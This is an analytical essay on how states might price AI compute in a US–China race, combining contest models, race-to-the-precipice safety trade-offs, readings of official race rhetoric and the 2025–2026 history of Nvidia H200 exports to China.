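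Economists have known for decades that a laggard may give up. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the idea to 1980s models of patent races, in which firms watch one another's progress. But some of this discouragement comes from the choice of formula. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) describes Tullock's family of formulas as "suppressive by construction". In the formula above, every chip the leader adds lowers what a chip is worth to the follower, whatever the value of *r*. The same paper uses a cubic formula with a separate term for how one side's investment affects the return on the other's, so investment by one side can either discourage or encourage the other. An analyst who reports that State A would be discouraged should say whether that result comes from evidence about AI or from the formula.

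The exponent is a judgement, since nobody has watched a race of this kind finish. Published work gives at most a hint of what modellers consider plausible. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a related formula in which the chance of winning depends on a capability gap divided by a number for technological uncertainty. If that gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' compute, their formula becomes Tullock's, with *r* equal to one divided by the uncertainty. The uncertainty values they plot, 0.1 and 0.2, would then correspond to exponents of 10 and 5. At *r* = 10, one more chip is worth about half a cent to State A. They chose those values to show how the game changes, and their gap also covers research progress and GDP, so this compares assumptions and gives no evidence about compute.

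### Mixing the two beliefs

The contest price can now replace the guess in the weighted average. With 10% on the winner-take-all case at *r* = 1 and 90% on the normal-technology case, a chip is worth

0.1 × $180,000 + 0.9 × $30,000 = $45,000.

Believing there is a 10% chance of a decisive race raises the price by half. Paying $35,000 to break a chip was worthwhile at the guessed $300,000, but a 2% chance gives an average of only $33,000. The probability would have to exceed about 3.3% for the payment to be worthwhile.

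A state should also average over its uncertainty about the exponent. Suppose the 10% splits evenly between *r* = 1 and *r* = 4. At *r* = 4, adding a chip to the race is worth only $1,200, but the state can put the chip to ordinary work instead, provided the race leaves it time to earn. The entry for *r* = 4 should therefore be $30,000, which makes the average $37,500. For the same reason, a state's estimate should rarely fall much below the market price, however hopeless its position in the race.

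### When the winner may lose control

The contest price treats victory as a clean prize, but a state that hurries also raises the risk of losing control of its system.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this trade-off. Each of several teams has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that wins safely gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 minus its "enmity", so an enmity of 1 means that the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

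Each team reduces its safety until the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for two teams when capability can vary as much as safety.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

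Knowing the teams' relative strength makes things worse here, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and one that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

The gain from winning, compared with letting another team win, equals enmity multiplied by the safety level. Enmity corresponds to the stake, so the stake has to be reduced by the chance that the winner's system fails. If that chance is 50%, the $180,000 chip is worth $90,000. Safety also depends on enmity. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts safety from 1 to 0.5, so the product stays at 0.5. Teams that care twice as much about winning take so much more risk that they gain no more from winning than before.

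A more harmful catastrophe reduces the value of chips further only if the rival is careful. In the payoff formula that Roussel and colleagues use, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, and the catastrophe harms both sides. When both states race, the risk is 15% whoever wins, so an extra chip changes each state's odds of winning but not the chance of catastrophe. The size of the harm therefore doesn't affect the chip's value. That value falls only from $180,000 to $153,000, because the winner's system has an 85% chance of working.

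If the rival has paused to make its system safe, each extra chip A puts into the race shifts some probability of winning from a careful state to a careless one. Suppose A thinks a catastrophe is worse than losing by the same amount that winning is better. Its stake is then 85% of *W* minus 15% of *W*, or 70% of *W*, and the chip is worth $126,000. If the catastrophe is worse than losing by more than about 5.7 times that amount, extra compute for the race has a negative value. The threshold for pausing is also lower when the rival has paused. With a winner-take-all prize, equal capabilities and an uncertainty of 0.1, a state does better to pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good if its rival has paused, compared with about 8.9 times if its rival is racing.

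The 15% figure rests on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. They also assume that a state that pauses runs no risk, which favors pausing.

Fudenberg and Koh add time to the problem, and note that their two firms could stand for states. Each firm keeps improving its technology until it decides to stop, and the danger depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as the next step raises its profits proportionally faster than it raises the risk of ruin. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows the other will stop too. If they find out slowly enough, they can race until disaster strikes.

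In that model, a state that is nine to one behind adds no danger by adding chips, since it isn't at the frontier. Its discount for loss of control should therefore depend mainly on how careful it thinks its rival is. The result also depends heavily on what each state can see of the other's activity. If a government could verify that its rival had stopped, it would have little reason to pay race prices. Without verification, it might keep paying them long after both sides wanted to quit.

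### When the stake has no limit

Some officials would reject a stake of $10 trillion and say that losing the race would mean the end of their state, on which no one can put a price. The value of a chip grows in proportion to *W*, so if *W* is unlimited, every chip has an infinite price, even if the probability is one in a million. So does anything else that improves the odds even slightly, such as a spy, a power station or one more graduate student in machine learning. An infinite price can't help an official decide whether to pay $35,000 or $35 million to unlock a chip. If a catastrophe is also infinitely bad, the discounted stake is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

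An official with unlimited aims can still choose sensibly between instruments, because *W* cancels out of the comparison. With *r* = 1, each unlocked chip adds about 1.8 chances in 100 million to A's odds. A billion dollars adds 0.051 percentage points if spent on breaking chips at $35,000 each, and 0.040 if spent on smuggled chips at $45,000 each. Breaking chips is therefore the better buy at any stake. The calculation doesn't give a spending limit, which depends on the state's means.

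In Tullock's contest, two equal states spend in proportion to the stake until they reach their budget limits. Suppose the stake is worth *W*, and a state that spends *a* against a rival's *b* wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each state adds money until the last dollar returns one dollar in expected winnings. That happens when *Wb*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1, which for equal states gives *a* = *b* = *W*/4. With a stake of $10 trillion, each state spends $2.5 trillion. If the stake doubles, both states double their spending and the odds stay even.

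Now suppose that neither state can raise more than $500 billion. The last dollar each spends still returns five dollars in expected winnings, so both spend all they have. Raising the stake a thousandfold does not change how much they spend.

The extreme case is an all-pay contest, in which the bigger spender always wins and neither side gets its money back. With no limit on spending, two states that value the prize equally have to vary their spending unpredictably, and each spends half of *W* on average. If both face the same cap, and it is below half of *W*, they spend up to it and leave the result to chance. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale found in a 1998 article on political lobbying that a cap can raise total spending. Suppose one side values the prize at $10 trillion and the other at $2 trillion. Without a cap, the first side can always outbid the second, which usually spends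 nothing, and together they spend about $1.2 trillion on average. A cap of $900 billion prevents the first side from outbidding the second, so both find it worthwhile to spend the full amount, for a total of $1.8 trillion.

When budgets are unequal, the result reverses. Suppose both states value the prize at $10 trillion, but A can raise at most $500 billion while its rival can raise $1 trillion. The rival can always outspend A. In equilibrium, A stays out 95% of the time and spends only $12.5 billion on average. If the stake rises to $100 trillion, A stays out 99.5% of the time and spends less on average, because the rival is more likely to spend whatever it takes to win.

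An unlimited stake makes a state spend everything only if spending gives it some chance of winning. Under Tullock's formula, even the smallest contestant has a chance, but in an all-pay contest against a richer rival, a state may have none. Real contests probably lie between the two, because luck plays a part in research but can't easily overcome a ninefold advantage in compute.

### What published race models assume about compute

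Few published models of AI competition between states can be used to price a chip, because most leave out compute or include it only as part of another variable. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first but imposes a shared cost if it leads to a riskier AGI. If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country accelerates when the extra chance of being first, multiplied by the difference between the first and second movers' payoffs, exceeds that shared cost. For example, if accelerating raises the chance from 50% to 60% and the difference in payoffs is $10 trillion, accelerating is worth $1 trillion before subtracting the shared cost. Calculating a value per chip also requires the number of chips acceleration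 takes, which the model doesn't include. If it took 10 million, the average would be $100,000 per chip.

*Racing to the Precipice* assigns each team's capability at random. In *Racing to Ruin*, technology advances at a constant speed until a firm stops, so spending more can't speed it up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lets the economic value of AGI fluctuate at random, so the stake can change while a state is still working out how to unlock its chips. It also makes a safe result more likely the longer a state spends on research before deployment. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from simpler games and extends them to risks that accumulate over time, which could make cooperation on nonproliferation attractive. None of these models was meant to value hardware, so they don't prove that states will pay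 any price for compute.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to the case of governed chips because it concerns agreements that hardware controls would help enforce. It sets the value of both sides keeping an agreement at 1 and measures the value of winning a race relative to that. The other inputs are the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing and the chance that the first side to break the agreement goes on to win. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If monitors catch a violation quickly, the violator's chance of winning may be close to 50%, so breaking the agreement is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9. That is less than 1, so the state keeps the agreement. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 70%, breaking the agreement is worth 1.26. A state that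 believes a tolerable peace is available should therefore price extra compute using the gap between winning and that peace, which is smaller than the gap between winning and defeat.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives compute an explicit price. Competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and a change in the price of compute changes how they divide it. Giving cheaper compute to a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often make things worse. A cheap way of unlocking chips would work much like a subsidy to a state's programme, so it could change how much risk the state takes as well as its chance of winning.

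The most direct link between chips and power is in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), which assumes that a nation's AI power depends on its total computing capability in zettaFLOPS (a billion trillion calculations a second). But the paper's diagrams also include electricity, water and skilled workers, and a shortage of any of these can limit a country with plenty of chips. If State A has no spare electricity for its 100,000 chips, unlocking them is worth nothing until it builds more generating capacity. Clancy and Naugle also compare AI models to generations of fighter aircraft, where a few modern planes can beat a larger fleet of old ones. On that view, adding up H100-equivalents may mislead, because a state with many chips but no current model could still lose.

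### Signs of a bad estimate

Several mistakes produce a number that looks reasonable until someone checks how it was made.

- The estimate divides the whole stake by the state's stock of chips. For State A that gives $10 trillion / 5 million = $2 million a chip, eleven times the marginal value. It credits the chips with a certain victory, and it confuses the average chip with the next one.
- The estimate multiplies the price of one chip by a very large stock. With *r* = 1, 40 million extra chips at $180,000 each would come to $7.2 trillion. They would actually raise A's chance from 10% to 50%, which is worth $4 trillion. For 100,000 chips the error is tiny.
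- The estimate uses one middling exponent in place of a range. If *r* is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the average contest price is about $90,600. Pricing a single contest at *r* = 2.5 gives about $20,400.
- The stake is the total value of AI. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Much of that would reach countries that lose the race, or that never enter it. The stake is only the part that depends on who wins.
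- The two sides' stocks count different things. If 40% of each side's chips do frontier training, A has 2 million in the race and its rival 18 million, and one more training chip is worth $450,000. An extra chip that spends only 40% of its time on training is worth $180,000 again. Mixing the two conventions can more than double the answer.
- The rival never reacts. If the rival adds a chip for every one that A unlocks, A's chips are worth about $159,000 each with *r* = 1. If it adds nine for each one, they are worth nothing, because the ratio hasn't changed. Whether it would react depends partly on whether it notices, and a state that breaks its chips in secret may get closer to the full $180,000.

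## What governments say about an AI race, and how far to believe it

In the last calculation, a 10% chance of a decisive race raised the price of an unlocked chip from $30,000 to $45,000. Outsiders cannot observe the probability a government has in mind. They can see its plans, speeches and orders, which officials write for an audience. Many of these contain a race narrative, public talk that presents AI as a contest between states that one side will win. A leader may talk this way out of conviction, to get a budget passed, or because voters like the idea of winning.

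People use the word "race" for claims of very different strength. Someone who believes AI is a normal technology can agree that the leading country will earn more and set the technical standards. But paying several times the market price for a chip is justified only if the loser can never recover. So when someone describes AI as a race, it helps to ask what they think happens to the country that comes second.

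### Washington: from a Manhattan Project to "Super Intelligence"

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Its purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission described as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for the supplies they need.

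This is about as close as an official American body has come to the winner-take-all belief. But the commission only advises, and one commissioner who promoted the idea, Jacob Helberg, was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. A year later, in November 2025, President Trump made a weaker version of the comparison. He likened his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but he ordered the Energy Department to use its laboratories' data and supercomputers to speed up science, which someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could support.

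The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by declaring a race for global dominance, but the prize it describes is more modest: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. By that description, the country with the second-largest ecosystem would be poorer and less influential but still a great power. The plan deals largely with data centres, electricity, exports and adoption, and also recommends that officials explore location checks on AI chips. It has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, though Graylin writes that neither this plan nor China's plan of the same month mentions the other country.

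Trump's own language goes further. In July 2026 he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). At the United Nations on 22 September he promised to resist a "globalist scheme" to control AI and claimed to lead China "by a lot", as Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reported. A week later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he predicted a winner, a loser and "probably" no second place, which, taken literally, leaves the runner-up with nothing.

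He also changed the government's term for AI. Walker (2026) reported on 22 September, in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, that official documents would use "super intelligence". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the executive order of 29 September directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days.

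The word "superintelligence" is no longer good evidence of what an American official believes. The White House says that America.gov, its new website for federal services, will use "Super Intelligence" to help people find government information. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article from VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, says that SI is what most people call AI. Before September 2026, an official who wrote about superintelligence probably meant a machine far more capable than people. Since then the word may refer to a chatbot on a benefits page, so an analyst who counts its appearances will mistake a change in vocabulary for a surge of belief in such machines.

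On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government that expected one company's model to determine the fate of nations might supervise that company more closely, but officials who want to win and think private firms move fastest when left alone could sign the same document.

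### Beijing: adoption targets and a plainer name

Chinese officials mostly write about AI as a technology to put into use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the "AI Plus" initiative. The council wants AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The initiative covers fields including science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The targets are for adoption within China, so a rival's progress doesn't make them harder to meet.

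China also wants to be first in AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China must become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips, while stressing practical applications. Three months later he publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He would probably be less likely to complain that too many provinces were building computing power if he thought the country's survival depended on it. But he was worried about waste, and badly planned data centres wouldn't help win a race either.

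Translation can also make official statements harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some translators render this as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. A reader who has only the English version may mistake the translator's interpretation for China's stated ambition.

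Beijing talks about cooperation in its dealings with Washington. After Trump's visit in May 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman called the two countries "leading AI powers" that need to work together (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The following month the party newspaper *People's Daily* described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation (Tian, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). But in July Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were attributing Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand in the race.

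After Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the State Council announced the same agreement as a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise match closely. Both include an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in the autumn, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

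That choice is weak evidence about whether Beijing expects superintelligence, since Beijing kept the usual word. It is better evidence about how far to trust the American account. When one government describes what both have agreed, the other's text may not support that description.

The pattern continued in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that "SI" makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Xinhua report that Xi wanted to keep AI under human control. VOA found no agreement on human involvement in any written statement from the talks. Bessent had set out the American position on 10 November, saying that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences while they exchange methods for testing models. The Straits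 Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech and said that a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Is China racing to the frontier?

Graylin thinks the two countries are pursuing different goals. He compares them to hunters, with the United States chasing a stag (superintelligence and permanent dominance) while China collects hares (AI in factories, hospitals and schools). His evidence is mostly about how widely people use Chinese AI. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has passed 100 million daily users, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. He also argues that Chinese laboratories release their models openly for commercial reasons and compete with one another far more than they coordinate. He says neither government knew much about what the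 Chinese laboratory DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied race rhetoric since the 2010s, finds little support for the claim that the Chinese state is racing the United States to superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He warns that Americans who act on the claim could make it true.

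Others think the race is real. Helberg defended the commission's proposal by arguing that China was already racing towards AGI. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to mount an enormous effort once it understood the stakes. Chinese companies say they want to reach the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path beyond AGI to superintelligence. Graylin himself accepts that the state can direct these firms when it sees a critical national interest.

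Official support for AGI may also take forms that American observers overlook. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe a city-wide programme of "embodied" AI, which learns from acting in the physical world, and see it as an alternative route to AGI. If they are right, a policy of spreading the use of AI can also be a way to pursue AGI.

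A shortage of chips makes the dispute hard to settle. A country that can't buy enough computing power for the largest training runs will concentrate on making good use of smaller models even if it would prefer to race, so its emphasis on adoption doesn't reveal its preference. What it does when offered better chips is more revealing, so its statements need to be checked against its purchases.

The disagreement also affects what Beijing would pay for a locked chip. If it cares mainly about adoption, it values the chip as scarce equipment, perhaps at the $48,700 calculated earlier for a state under export controls. If it is racing by training ever larger models, the contest price applies. If it is racing by another route, such as embodied AI or more efficient designs, it could fully believe that the race is decisive and still have little use for another 100,000 chips built for training large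 language models.

### The premise that Beijing expects to be disempowered

Some analysts argue that China's present statements matter less than what it would conclude if the United States came close to superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney examines the claim that rivals would sabotage a superintelligence project. His first premise is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power entirely or China would cease to be a great power.

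Delaney gives the premise a probability of about 70%. He expects Chinese spies and analysts to follow American progress closely, and thinks a runaway acceleration spread over months or years would give them time to notice it. He also thinks that a superintelligence its makers couldn't control would disempower China along with everyone else. His reasons for doubt are that nuclear deterrence is hard to overcome, that the effects of an unprecedented technology are hard to predict, and that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence.

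The figure is easy to misuse. It is one researcher's forecast, which relies on his expectation that China's awareness will grow in the coming years. The premise is also conditional, because China could accept it in full and still think that the United States won't get there alone for decades. Suppose Beijing accepts it and puts a 5% chance on a lone American superintelligence during a chip's working life. With the contest price of $180,000 from the earlier example, the chip is worth

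0.05 × $180,000 + 0.95 × $30,000 = $37,500.

An analyst who put Delaney's 70% into the same formula would get $135,000, more than three and a half times as much.

Even a frightened government might not spend its money on chips. It could fund sabotage instead, or rely on quickly copying its rivals, although Delaney notes that a shortage of compute could stop China from competing even if it had the same models.

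### How talk of a race raises the price of compute

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even if no race exists. They separated the risks of the rhetoric from the risks of an actual race and of somebody winning it. Among other things, they feared that the rhetoric would discourage cooperation and lead developers to neglect safety. Such rhetoric can also raise what a state will pay for compute.

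One way is through each side's beliefs about the other. If State A thinks its rival sees AI as a decisive contest, A has more reason to do the same, since being the only one not to race was the worst outcome in the simple games described earlier. Suppose A has 5 million chips and its rival goes from 45 million to 60 million. In the Tullock contest with *r* = 1, this lowers the value of A's next chip from $180,000 to about $142,000, because A is further behind. But if the purchase also persuades A to raise its probability of a decisive race from 10% to 30%, the expected value of that chip rises from $45,000 to about $63,600. A speech that raised the probability by as much would increase the chip's value more than the purchase does, because it wouldn't put A further behind.

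In the late 1950s, for example, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had overseen the build-up, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

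Race talk can also come from people who profit from it. The commission's proposal would have given AI companies long contracts, and an agency that warns of a race can ask for a larger budget. Graylin quotes a common Silicon Valley argument that companies can't accept regulation because China won't slow down. He replies that China regulates its AI industry more heavily than almost any other country. In September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. According to ChinaTechNews, Chinese officials and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of "fearmongering" to help the United States when he called for slower AI development.

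People can use talk of an AI race to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was going to win the race, and blamed Western regulation and energy costs. His company wanted to sell China more chips, while others cite the race as the reason to sell it none. Such claims affect what a state will pay because the people who gain from a high estimate of the stake often help to make it. If a ministry values the stake at $20 trillion instead of $10 trillion on the advice of an interested party, its contest price for a chip will double.

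Public promises can also be hard for leaders to abandon. The political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s that leaders suffer politically at home when they make a public threat and then back down, which he called an audience cost. A president who has told voters that there is no second place will be more humiliated by coming second. If avoiding that added humiliation is worth $1 trillion to the government, a stake of $10 trillion becomes $11 trillion, and a chip worth $180,000 becomes worth $198,000.

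This last effect looks weaker than the other two. Trump has talked about winning for years and still allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China under licence. In September 2026 both governments criticised the idea of restraining AI, and by the end of the month they had agreed on a dialogue about its risks. Leaders seem able to announce a race and make exceptions to it without much difficulty.

### Telling belief from rhetoric

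A statement is evidence of a belief only so far as people who lack the belief would be less likely to make it. Suppose an analyst starts by thinking there is a probability *q* that a government holds the winner-take-all belief. Let *a* be the chance that it would make the statement if it held the belief, and *b* the chance that it would if it didn't. After the statement, the probability should be

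*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are nearly equal, the statement barely matters, however dramatic it sounds. To estimate them, it helps to ask who is speaking, to whom, and what the speaker loses by saying it.

Trump said on 29 September that whoever wins super intelligence wins. His view matters because a president can approve chip sales, order cyberattacks and ask Congress for money. He was speaking to technology executives, with the press watching. The statement committed him to no spending and supported the light regulation he already wanted. He would probably have said it if he believed it, but he might well have said it as a sales pitch even if he didn't.

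China's cabinet, which can instruct ministries and provinces, issued the AI Plus guidelines in Chinese for the officials who have to carry them out. The guidelines modestly commit the government by setting dated targets that it may miss and that local officials will spend money trying to meet. This suggests that Beijing sincerely wants AI adopted quickly. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing isn't racing, since a government that was racing would probably want adoption too, and would have reasons to keep quiet about the race.

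The table starts from a 20% chance that each government holds the winner-take-all belief and uses guesses for the other inputs. The last row is an invented order that shows what a costly signal would do.

| Statement | Chance of it if the government believes (*a*) | Chance if it doesn't (*b*) | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump: whoever wins super intelligence wins | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| China's AI Plus guidelines | 80% | 95% | 17% |
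| An order taking a third of all AI chips from hospitals and banks for one training project | 30% | 3% | 71% |

Trump said much the same thing three times: in July, at the United Nations and at the signing. The second and third uses add almost no evidence, because a politician who likes a phrase will repeat it whether or not he believes it. An analyst who treated the three as independent evidence would raise their estimate from 20% to 38%, which is too much.

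Discounting statements that commit the speaker to nothing can also mislead. A leader may sincerely believe something that is convenient to say. The speaker also may not control the money for attacking chips, which could come from an intelligence service's own budget. A private instruction to that service would be better evidence than either country's public statements, but outsiders are unlikely to see it.

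## What governments pay for AI chips, and what they refuse

A state that pays $27,000 for a chip values it at $27,000 or more. A state that refuses the chip at that price may still value its computing power at more than $27,000, because accepting a foreign chip can also do harm, for example by taking customers from domestic chipmakers. If *v* is the value of the chip's computing power, *p* is its price and *d* is the harm the state expects from accepting it, the state buys when *v* is greater than *p* + *d* and refuses when it is smaller.

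So a refusal gives us an upper bound on *v* only if we have an upper bound on *d*. If State A in the earlier example were certain of a decisive race, it would value a chip at $180,000, but it could still refuse one at $27,000 if it thought that each import did more than $153,000 of damage to its other aims.

Nvidia's H200 is the most useful case, because for most of 2026 Washington was willing to sell it to China but Beijing was reluctant to take it.

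### The H200, from December 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25%. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the rule that followed in January. The Commerce Department would review each application instead of presuming denial. Exports to China could not exceed half the quantity the seller shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected its 25% as a tariff when they entered the country on their way to China.

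Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had some 700,000 in stock. At about $27,000 each, 2 million would cost about $54 billion. But in January Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Later that month Beijing reportedly approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

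The approvals produced almost no deliveries. In May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said it had earned nothing from H200s in China and did not know whether Beijing would let any in. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that officials had promised Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek a limited number of the chips. Each company had to say how many it needed and why, and the total might be below 200,000, less than half of January's figure.

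The first Nvidia H200 chips reached China in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them. The American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but ByteDance and Tencent each received only about 10,000.

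About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, carried by CNA). By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had come in by indirect routes.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the American licence records on 19 November, announcing the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia H200s and similar AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The largest approvals were for 75,000 chips from one supplier to one customer, and Mathur, in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports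 to China*, found that the records still listed them as "not shipped". The 3.4 million is a poor measure of demand, because one customer may have asked both suppliers to meet the same need.

Two days before the committee published the records, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, without giving a reason or saying whether the halt was permanent. It had sold $2.4 billion of these products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sold or the Reuters sources had the number wrong. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed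 H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Jensen Huang told Congress in written remarks at the start of December that he still wants Nvidia to sell to China within limits that protect national security (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

### What the chips cost inside China

Prices in the unofficial market rose steeply while the stock remained in Hong Kong. The table converts yuan to dollars at the rate in CNA's report, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

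| Chips | Asking or listed price | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| H200, direct from Nvidia, December 2025 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| H200 cards, university purchase, October 2026 | 437,350 yuan each | $66,000 |
| Server with eight H200s, mainland offer, late October 2026 | Over 6 million yuan | $112,500 |
| Server with newer Blackwell chips, same period | Over 20 million yuan | $375,000 if it holds eight |

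*Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the university's purchase. The two server prices come from one person who spoke to Reuters. They are asking prices, and nobody has confirmed a sale. They somewhat overstate the cost of each chip, because a server also contains processors, memory and networking equipment. The H200 server's price roughly tripled in a year, a comparison this problem doesn't affect. An eight-chip Blackwell server sells for roughly half a million dollars in the United States, so a Chinese buyer would pay about six times as much for a machine that Washington forbids Nvidia to sell in China.

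A buyer could pay these prices without believing in a decisive race. In the earlier calculation, a chip that earned $12,000 in its first year was worth about $29,200. To be worth $112,500, it would have to earn about $46,000 that year, or a little over $5 for every hour of the year. That is a high rent, but a company with customers waiting and no other source of chips might pay it.

The import block is expensive. A company that pays $112,500 for a chip that Nvidia would sell for $27,000 loses about $85,000 because it can't use the official route. Multiplying that loss by 600,000 would overstate the total, because the unofficial market is small and the price would fall towards Nvidia's if Beijing released the whole stock.

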